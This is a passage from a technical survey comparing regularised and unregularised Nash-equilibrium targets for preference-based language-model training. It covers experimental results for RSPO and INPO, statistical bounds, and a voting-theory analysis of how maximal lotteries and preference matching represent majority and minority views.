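Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, tested whether a penalty improves self-play in practice. Their method, Regularized Self-Play Policy Optimization, adds the term λR(π, π_ref) to the loss of SPPO, a self-play method with no fixed reference. R can be any of several measures of distance from the reference. One is the usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), which they call reverse KL. Another is forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), which becomes infinite if the policy stops giving a response that the reference gives. A third is the χ² divergence, which is half the sum of (π(y) − π_ref(y))²/π_ref(y) over responses y. Reverse KL and χ² meet the convexity condition in their convergence theorem. Forward KL does not meet it alone, but does when mixed with reverse KL.

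The coefficient λ is on a different scale from τ. With reverse KL and exact gradients, a policy that training no longer changes satisfies the equation for π_τ with τ = λ/(2η). At η = 500, the step size Liu and colleagues used for COMAL, a λ of 0.5 would correspond to a τ of 0.0005.

In theory, a χ² penalty handles the misrated answer much better than a KL penalty. Under KL, a response's odds grow exponentially with 1/τ, but under χ² its probability grows only in proportion to 1/τ, so a very rare response stays rare at weaker penalties. In the three-answer example, the policy with a χ² penalty of strength 0.01 gives the good answer 99.8% of the time and the odd one 0.2%. People prefer this policy to its best rival in 49.9% of comparisons, compared with 47.0% for the best KL penalty.

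The KL penalties did better in the experiments, however. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct for three iterations with PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, whose length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. Self-BLEU measures the overlap between 16 responses to the same prompt, so a lower score means more variety.

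| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO, no penalty | 28.5% | 0.758 |
| RSPO, χ² | 30.0% | 0.739 |
| RSPO, reverse KL | 34.2% | 0.691 |
| RSPO, forward and reverse KL | 35.4% | 0.714 |

The mixture of forward and reverse KL also raised the uncorrected win rate from 31.0% to 38.3%, while average response length rose only from 2,163 to 2,286. On Llama-3-8B, reverse KL raised the length-controlled win rate from 38.8% to 43.7%, but responses became about a fifth longer. The gain on Gemma-2-2B was just over one point. Forward KL alone did worse than no penalty on Llama.

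Tuning may account for part of these gains. Tang and colleagues tried several divergences and strengths for RSPO but ran SPPO with its default settings. Changing the forward KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 cut the Mistral result from 35.4% to 32.2%. Average scores from ArmoRM, a reward model not used in training, also differed little, at 0.716 for SPPO and 0.719 for RSPO.

### Is over-optimisation the cause?

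Tang and colleagues ran SPPO for nine iterations to see what happens without a penalty. The length-controlled win rate peaked at 29.2% in the third iteration and fell to 24.5% by the ninth. Over those six iterations, the uncorrected win rate fell by only about one point, while the responses grew by two thirds. This fits a preference model that overrates length, but Tang and colleagues offer over-optimisation only as a hypothesis. Confirming it would take evidence that PairRM's ratings kept rising while the outside judge's fell.

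A comparison with a stronger preference model supports their hypothesis. When Tang and colleagues trained Llama with GPM-8B, a preference model about 20 times the size of PairRM, they reported an improvement of only 0.44 points, though they do not make clear which two models this figure compares. They also found that RSPO with the small preference model did about as well as SPPO with the large one. Together, these results suggest that the penalty added little once the preference model was better.

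Another of their results, however, suggests that the penalty did more than hold the policy back from answers that PairRM overrates. On held-out prompts, PairRM preferred the Mistral model trained with RSPO to the one trained with SPPO 57% of the time. If holding the policy back were the penalty's only benefit, PairRM should have preferred the SPPO model. The penalty seems to have also made training more effective at winning the unregularised game. Response length is further evidence of an effect on training, since a stronger reverse KL penalty towards the original Mistral model made answers longer, even though that model writes shorter answers than the trained ones.

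Tang and colleagues also give a toy game in which the learned payoffs are wrong and a penalty brings training closer to the true equilibrium. They place the true equilibrium between the reference and the equilibrium of the learned payoffs, so pulling training towards the reference also pulls it towards the true equilibrium. The game shows how a penalty can help, but it isn't evidence of how often one does.

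*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* shows that weakening the penalty need not lower the win rate. With INPO's default settings and a τ of 0.0025, Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 34.8% before training to 53.7%. With a quarter of that τ and a step size eight times as large, the win rate after training was only 30.2%, lower than before training. The paper's own method, DENPO, achieved its best result, 58.3%, with the same smaller τ and larger step size. DENPO adds a term that keeps each new policy close to the current one, and also looks for opponents that expose gaps in the data. INPO's decline came with larger steps as well as a weaker penalty, so unstable updates may have caused it.

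### Learning from fewer comparisons

Another argument for the regularised game is that its equilibrium is less sensitive to small random errors in the estimated preferences. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a model in which each response has d features and a matrix of unknown weights combines the features of two responses into a win probability. Preferences in this model can be cyclic.

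For a KL penalty and an ordinary preference table, the argument is short. (This version is new but follows the structure of their proof.) Suppose every entry of the estimated table is within ε of the truth, and let π̂ be the regularised equilibrium of the estimated game. In that game a rival π has a payoff of 1/2 − τK, where K is KL(π‖π̂). The true payoff differs by an estimation error, but this error is zero when π equals π̂, because any policy wins exactly half of its comparisons against itself. For other rivals it is at most ε times the total difference between the two policies' probabilities, and that difference is at most √(2K). The rival's true advantage is therefore at most

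ε√(2K) − τK ≤ ε²/(2τ)

Without the penalty, the corresponding bound is ε. If the estimates are accurate to within two percentage points and τ is 0.1, the penalty tightens the guarantee from 2 percentage points to 0.2. A rival must move away from π̂ to exploit an estimation error, and the penalty reduces what it gains by moving.

The error in an estimated win rate shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so squaring it makes a large difference over time. Lee and colleagues bound the policy's total shortfall over T rounds of learning, with one comparison per round. The bound grows as (log T)²/τ or as √T log T, whichever is smaller. Earlier logarithmic bounds relied on special properties of KL, and one of them grew exponentially with 1/τ. Lee and colleagues need only a strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upwards at some minimum rate in every direction.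 They also assume that the developer can sample responses that cover every direction of the feature space.

The faster rate is of little use at the penalty strengths used in language-model experiments. If we ignore every factor except τ and T, its bound falls below the other one at τ = 0.00067 only after about a billion comparisons.

More importantly, both bounds measure the shortfall in the regularised game. A bound for the preference game must also include the bias from the penalty. Against a rival at divergence D from the reference, the guarantee for π̂ becomes ε²/(2τ) + τD, which is ε√(2D) at the best choice of τ. If ε is two percentage points and the rival gives only the best one in a thousand of the reference's responses, D is 6.9 and this minimum is 7.4 points. The unregularised equilibrium of the same estimated table loses at most two points. A developer who wants the regularised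 equilibrium for its own sake does get the statistical benefit, but this is not a reason to choose it.

A small τ can also make the regularised game hard to learn. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* constructs a game in which INPO has the same problem as online DPO and needs a number of samples exponential in 1/τ. At τ = 0.01, INPO would still have at least a 90% chance of a large gap in that game after a billion samples. Another algorithm in the paper avoids this by choosing informative opponents, and its total gap grows as log T/τ. But it has to solve a whole estimated game in every round, which is not practical for a language model.

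### Recent work that keeps the penalty

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* and Lee and colleagues both include the penalties when they define a policy's gap, so π_τ has no bias by their measure. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that maximising learned preferences alone often leads to a loss of diversity and to reward hacking, in which a policy exploits faults in the learned rating.

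Horwitz and colleagues keep the penalty but change the win-rate part of the payoff, because they argue that an average win rate hides how the wins are distributed. Suppose one answer wins half the time against everything an opponent might say, while another wins 90% of the time against half of the opponent's answers and 10% against the rest. Both average 50%. If a player instead counts only the worse half of the cases, the first answer still scores 50% and the second scores 10%.

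In a risk-sensitive preference game, each player replaces the average with a convex risk measure, a formula from finance that gives bad outcomes extra weight. The equilibrium condition is the same as for π_τ, except that a risk-adjusted win rate replaces the average. Horwitz and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is symmetric, so self-play with a single model is still enough.

In this game, the penalty is also needed to guarantee convergence. The two players' win rates always cancel in the proof that π_τ is unique, but risk-adjusted win rates may not. The guarantee therefore depends on τ minus a quantity set by the risk measure, and it fails if τ is too small. Horwitz and colleagues report that their policies improve on safety without a significant loss in average win rate.

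### Choosing a target

A moving reference does not limit how far the policy moves in total, although supporters of the unregularised target can reply that it also keeps each step small. In the example with the odd answer, n exact rounds with a moving reference and τ = 0.1 give the same policy as one round with τ = 0.1/n. Judged by people's preferences, the policy's worst-case win rate is 46.9% after four rounds, 38.5% after six and 11.7% after ten. Stopping after four rounds would work almost as well as the best fixed penalty, but the developer would not know to stop from the preference model's ratings. Supporters can also point out that COMAL did little harm to general benchmark scores, but its runs had only three rounds, and tests of mathematics or general knowledge are not designed to detect answers that a preference model overrates.

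The unregularised equilibrium is a reasonable target if the preference model stays accurate on the trained policy's responses. To help keep it accurate, the developer can collect human comparisons between each new policy's responses and update the preference model before continuing. The unregularised equilibrium is the more valuable target if the best answers are very rare under the starting model, since a fixed penalty may keep them rare.

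The regularised equilibrium is the safer choice if the preference model is fixed and training will be long. It is also safer if the developer has independent reasons to trust the starting model, for example because it has passed safety tests. The penalty should then be strong enough to matter, and the developer cannot judge this from win rates under the preference model.

Human judges can settle the question for a particular policy with a modest number of comparisons. A developer can show them the responses whose probability has grown by the largest factor relative to the reference, because these will include misrated answers if training has begun to exploit an error. In the example, at τ = 0.027, the good answer has become eight times as common and the odd one about 320 times as common. The preference model predicts that the odd answer beats the good one 60% of the time. A hundred human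 comparisons would show that the true figure is closer to 10%, at a stage when the policy still gives the odd answer only 3% of the time. If people instead confirmed the prediction, the developer would have good reason to weaken the penalty or move the reference.

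## Does the unregularised equilibrium represent people's preferences?

The unregularised equilibrium represents what majorities choose between pairs of responses, but not how many people hold each view. If 51% of people prefer answer a to answer b, the equilibrium policy always gives a. The regularised equilibrium π_τ sometimes gives b, but how often depends heavily on the reference policy. These problems arise even if the preference model makes no errors, as this section assumes.

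### The equilibrium as a voting rule

Voting theorists have studied this equilibrium since the 1960s under the name "maximal lottery". A lottery is a probability distribution over the candidates, which here are responses. If N(y, y′) is the number of people who prefer y to y′, a lottery π is maximal when, for every other lottery π′,

Σ π(y)π′(y′)[N(y, y′) − N(y′, y)] ≥ 0

Dividing the bracket by the number of people turns it into 2P(y ≻ y′) − 1, so the condition becomes P(π ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2. This is the 50% guarantee that defines a Nash equilibrium of the preference game. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove the equivalence in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. Their proof also covers people who are indifferent between two responses, as long as they pick each with probability 1/2. Machine-learning researchers also call the equilibrium policy the von Neumann winner.

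The main argument for maximal lotteries is that they always choose the Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each of the others, when one exists. Suppose a is the Condorcet winner and some policy π occasionally gives another response. Always answering a ties with π when π gives a, and wins more than half the time when π gives anything else. So π is not an equilibrium, and the only equilibrium is to always answer a.

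Reward models do not have this property. They rank responses by average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, two of five people rank red first, green second and blue last, while the other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Red wins seven pairwise votes in total, blue six and green two, so a policy that maximises the reward answers "red", even though a majority prefers blue to either alternative. If green is removed, the policy answers "blue", although nobody's preference between red and blue has changed.

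Maura-Rivero and colleagues confirmed this by fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B on 2,048 synthetic comparisons. Ordinary RLHF almost always gave red when green was available and blue when it wasn't, while SPO, the self-play method, gave blue in both cases. When they replaced the preferences with a cycle, SPO gave each colour about a third of the time and RLHF settled on one of them. The cycle result is weak evidence because they also used an entropy bonus and filled a tenth of each batch with uniformly sampled colours. Both push a policy towards an even split, which was also the equilibrium in this case.

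Adding an equally good wording of a response also leaves that response's total share of the unregularised equilibrium unchanged, a property that voting theorists call clone consistency. In the earlier example with two wordings of the outdoors answer, an equilibrium could divide that answer's share between them in any way, but the total was still a third. The regularised equilibrium has this property only if the reference gives the two wordings together the probability that it used to give the first.

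A single Condorcet winner is unlikely among all possible texts. Maura-Rivero and colleagues reply that a summary of the French Revolution need only come from the Smith set, the smallest group of responses in which each member beats every response outside the group. The equilibrium guarantees this. If a policy sometimes gives a response from outside the Smith set, one can drop those responses and rescale the rest. The new policy ties with the part of the old one inside the set and beats the part outside it, so the old policy was not an equilibrium. (If the old policy never uses the set, any member of the set beats it.)

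### What happens to the 49%

The colour example also shows the main objection to the equilibrium. Two of the five people rank blue last but get it every time, while red, which everyone ranks first or second, never appears.

The objection is sharpest when opinion is almost evenly split. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, begin with a case in which 51% of annotators prefer one of two answers. The table compares three kinds of policy in this case, using the earlier formula for the regularised equilibrium with two answers. Each entry is the probability of the majority's answer, a. (The calculations here and in the later examples are new, unless a source is named.)

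| Policy | Reference gives a 10% | Reference gives a 50% | Reference gives a 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| π_τ, τ = 0.008 | 27.9% | 77.7% | 93.3% |
| π_τ, τ = 0.1 | 10.9% | 52.5% | 81.6% |
| Proportional answers | 51% | 51% | 51% |

The regularised equilibrium can match the proportions, but only by coincidence. If the reference gives the preferred answer half the time, they match at τ ≈ 0.25, and if it gives it 10% of the time, at τ ≈ 0.0045. If the reference gives it 80% of the time, no positive τ works, because the penalised policy never gives the preferred answer less often than the reference does. A τ that works for one prompt generally won't work for another. At τ = 0.25 with an even reference, when 90% of people prefer an answer, the policy gives it only 83% of the time.

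Proportional answering spreads disappointment more evenly, but it has a drawback too, since fewer people get the answer they prefer on average. If everyone asks the question, always answering a gives 51% of people the answer they prefer. Under the proportional policy, members of the majority get their preferred answer 51% of the time and members of the minority 49% of the time, for an average of 50.02%. With a 90% majority, the average falls from 90% to 82%.

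The duality gap differs little between the two policies. If a majority of size p prefers a, the proportional policy's win rate against "always a" falls short of 50% by (1 − p)(p − 1/2). That is half a percentage point when p is 51%, and at most 6.25 points for any p. A moderate regularisation bias can therefore change the duality gap more than the choice between giving 49% of people their preferred answer about half the time and never giving it to them.

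Xiao and colleagues want proportional answers only for prompts whose answers depend on opinion. If a fifth of annotators prefer a wrong answer to a factual question, a policy that matches preferences gives the wrong answer a fifth of the time. The conflict also shrinks when what the user wants is clear from the prompt, because the preferences and the equilibrium are then specific to that prompt.

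### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for a policy that virtually ignores minority preferences, which they attribute to the KL penalty. In ordinary RLHF the penalised optimum is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ), with τ now in units of reward. If τ is 1 and the reference gives two answers equally often, the odds between them are the Bradley-Terry odds, so the policy matches people's preferences. If the reference favours one answer, its own odds multiply the Bradley-Terry odds. For example, if 51% of people prefer one answer, the trained policy gives that answer as often as the reference does, to within a tenth of a percentage point, whether the reference gives it 99% of the time or 1%.

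Large imbalances in probability are common between whole responses. Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt from Llama-2-7B and from OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, the model gave one response a far higher probability than the other, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is part of the cause, since every extra token makes a response less probable. The reference model's odds between a short and a long answer may therefore be a poor guide to which view is more common, even in its own training data.

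Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), who are not the developers of COMAL, use the same name in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* for a policy that ends up giving only the response with the highest reward. A weak penalty causes this kind of collapse, while a strong penalty towards a lopsided reference causes the kind that Xiao and colleagues describe. Changing τ can therefore replace one with the other.

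### A penalty that matches proportions

Xiao and colleagues looked for a term R(π(y)) that, added to the reward, makes the optimal policy proportional to exp(r(y)). They call this the preference-matching policy. For two answers it gives the Bradley-Terry proportions, such as 51 to 49. At the optimum, the derivative of π(y)[r(y) + R(π(y))] must be the same for every response. Since r(y) has to equal log π(y) plus a constant, this requires

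d/dπ [πR(π)] = −log π + a constant

Integrating and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The constants do not affect the optimum, so only the −log π term matters, and its average is the entropy of the policy. The theorem states that preference matching holds if and only if R has this form. It assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model or its extension to more than two options, that the policy can represent any distribution, and that training finds the global optimum.

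Like any entropy bonus, this term is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform reference, here with a coefficient of 1. The coefficient must stay at 1, because any other value would exaggerate or flatten the preferences. A language model can't serve as the reference either, because its probabilities would again multiply the odds.

An entropy bonus pulls the model towards a uniform distribution over texts, almost all of which are gibberish. In the experiments, OPT-1.3B trained with the plain entropy bonus gave answers that did not read like natural language. Its perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to its own text, was 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore kept the entropy bonus only where the reference's probability was above a threshold, and used the ordinary KL penalty elsewhere. They prove matching within the set of responses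 above the threshold. The thresholds they tried, from 0.1 to 0.5, presumably apply to single tokens, because hardly any whole response is that probable. The theorem is about whole responses, so it does not directly cover that case.

The mismatch here is the KL divergence between the policy's odds and the reward model's odds on pairs of sampled responses. On Llama-2-7B it fell from 2.23 with ordinary RLHF to 1.57, and on OPT-1.3B from 1.16 to 0.68. The best result on Llama also came with longer responses, averaging 254 tokens instead of 108. The remaining mismatch is large. The experiment also compared the policy only with the reward model, so it doesn't test whether the answers matched people's views.

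A deeper problem with matching proportions between texts is that the result depends on how many wordings each answer has. Suppose 51% of people prefer every wording of answer a to every wording of answer b, and have no preference between wordings of the same answer. The preference-matching policy gives b less than 1% of the time if a has 1,000 wordings and b has ten, but about 99% of the time if those numbers are swapped. Maura-Rivero and colleagues discuss a similar example from earlier work, in which "cat" and "feline" are both rivals to "dog". The maximal lottery avoids this problem, but it never gives b. To match the proportions between views, a developer would have to group the wordings first.

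### Does a mixed equilibrium protect minorities?

Liu and colleagues give a more hopeful account of the unregularised game. Their equilibrium results concern the limit as the penalty goes to zero, and their main theorems assume that no two responses tie. They prove that only cycles can stop a reward model from agreeing with every majority choice. They also prove that there is an equilibrium that always gives the same response if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. Without one, every equilibrium is mixed, so the policy gives more than one response.

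Liu and colleagues argue that Condorcet winners are rare. In their probability model, each response has a positive weight between fixed limits. Each annotator ranks the responses by repeatedly drawing from those that remain, with probability proportional to weight. If the number of annotators stays fixed at three or more while the number of responses n grows, the probability of a Condorcet winner goes to zero. It falls roughly as 1/√n for three annotators and almost as fast as 1/n for a large panel. The probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast. They conclude that the game can preserve minority preferences without explicit regularisation.

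This conclusion depends on keeping the panel small. In the same probability model, a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′ with probability λ(y)/(λ(y) + λ(y′)), where λ is the weight. This is the Bradley-Terry model with log λ as the score. The preferences of the whole population therefore contain no cycles, and if one response has the largest weight, it is the Condorcet winner. For any fixed set of responses, adding enough annotators makes the panel's majorities agree with the population's. The cycles in the theorem arise because a few people decide a huge number of contests, so the resulting variety in answers reflects who happened to be on the panel.

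Real populations may also have cyclic preferences. Liu and colleagues find by simulation that about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings of three responses produce a cycle. Even when there is a cycle, a mixed equilibrium does not weight each view in proportion to the number of people who hold it.

In a version of the Sunday example with different group sizes, 45% of users rank outdoors first, then reading, then television. Another 30% rank reading first, then television, then outdoors, and the remaining 25% rank television first, then outdoors, then reading. Majorities still form the same cycle.

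| Answer | First choice of | Share in the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 45% | 50% |
| Reading | 30% | 10% |
| Television | 25% | 40% |

More people put reading first than put television first, but reading gets only a quarter of television's share. In a cycle of three, each answer's share is proportional to the margin by which one of the other two beats the other. Reading's share is small because television beats outdoors by only 55 to 45. The mixture makes the policy hard to beat, and it matches the distribution of opinion only by coincidence.

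The equilibrium can also leave out a response from the Smith set. Liu and colleagues give an example in which four responses form a cycle. The only equilibrium gives three of them a probability of one third each and the fourth a probability of zero, although two thirds of people prefer the fourth to one of the other three.

### Changing the payoff

A developer could try to fix this by paying players something other than their win rate. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replace the payoff P(y ≻ y′) with Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) for a general function Ψ, again assuming that no two responses tie. They prove the following conditions, the last two for functions that are continuous at 1/2:

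- The game selects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one if and only if Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t above 1/2 and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2.
- Given that property, its solutions are always mixed when there is no Condorcet winner if and only if, in addition, Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for every t.
- Its solutions always stay within the Smith set if and only if Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2 and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t.

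A preference model can get the size of every majority wrong and still select the Condorcet winner, as long as it identifies which response the majority prefers in each pair and returns 1/2 for a response against itself. Shi and colleagues present this as a sign of robustness. It also means that the size of the minority doesn't affect the solution, which is the same whether the winner's majorities are 51% or 99%.

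The condition for the Smith set requires the two win probabilities for each pair of responses to add up to 1. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models used in practice do not guarantee this. Developers can enforce it by running the model on both orders of the two responses and averaging P(y ≻ y′) with 1 − P(y′ ≻ y).

Payoffs that meet all these conditions can still produce different equilibrium probabilities for the answers. If players in the modified Sunday example score +1 for the majority's choice, −1 for the other and 0 for a tie, the equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time instead of 50%, 10% and 40%. This payoff jumps at 1/2, but Shi and colleagues prove separately that it keeps solutions within the Smith set. The consistency theorems give no reason to prefer either set of probabilities.

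Matching proportions is harder, and it conflicts with selecting Condorcet winners, because Bradley-Terry preferences with a single top score always have a Condorcet winner and a matching policy must give the other responses too. Shi and colleagues show that dropping the requirement to select Condorcet winners does not solve the problem. They consider payoffs that equal a constant when the two responses are identical and otherwise are a smooth function of the ratio between the responses' target probabilities. Neither the constant nor the function may depend on the target policy or the number of responses. They prove that no such payoff makes every target with full support the unique solution of its game. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means no smooth Ψ can guarantee matching.

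The restriction on the number of responses, n, is essential. Shi and colleagues show that matching becomes possible if player 1 gains n − 1 for giving the same response as player 2 and otherwise loses the target probability of player 2's response divided by that of its own. With two responses, this is a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the choices to agree and the other wants them to differ, so both have to randomise. For a language model, n is the number of possible texts, which is astronomically large and in practice unknown to any developer.

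Adding a penalty is another way to avoid the theorem's result, because the theorem covers only games without one. With the payoff log(P(y ≻ y′)/P(y′ ≻ y)), which equals r(y) − r(y′) under the Bradley-Terry model, and a KL penalty of strength 1 towards a uniform reference, the best reply to any opponent is proportional to exp(r(y)). The preference-matching policy is therefore the only equilibrium. If proportions are the goal, this penalty is part of the correct target, and removing it would introduce a bias. However, the penalty also brings back the problems with gibberish and multiple wordings.

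Shi and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to define the preference-matching policy outside the Bradley-Terry model. A natural candidate is random dictatorship, a voting rule that picks a person at random and selects that person's first choice. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest that a pretrained language model already resembles this rule, with each person's influence depending on how much text they wrote.

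No method that uses only pairwise win rates can implement random dictatorship in general. Suppose half of the users rank outdoors first, then reading, then television, and the other half have the reverse ranking. Reading is nobody's first choice. In another population, half rank reading first, then outdoors, then television, and the other half have the reverse ranking. Here outdoors is nobody's first choice. A preference model would return 1/2 for every pair in both populations, so to match first choices, the developer would have to ask people for them.

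### Which preferences each target serves

The claim that the regularised equilibrium misses "true human preferences" is therefore right only if that phrase means the choices majorities make between pairs. The table applies this distinction to the exact solution each method is meant to find.

| Target | What it serves |
|---|---|
| Unregularised equilibrium (COMAL, MPO, ONPO, OMWU) | Majority comparisons |
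| Regularised equilibrium (Nash-MD, Online IPO, INPO, EGPO) | Neither in general, because the reference affects the shares |
| Highest reward, with no effective penalty | Majority comparisons if the Bradley-Terry model holds, otherwise neither in general |
| Preference matching | Proportions between texts, if the Bradley-Terry model holds |

Removing the regularisation bias brings the policy closer to the goal of a developer who wants the majority's answer, but it can move the policy further from the goal of one who wants minority views to appear in proportion. In the 51-to-49 case with an even reference, the policy with τ = 0.1 is 1.5 percentage points away from the 51-to-49 split, while the unregularised equilibrium is 49 points away.
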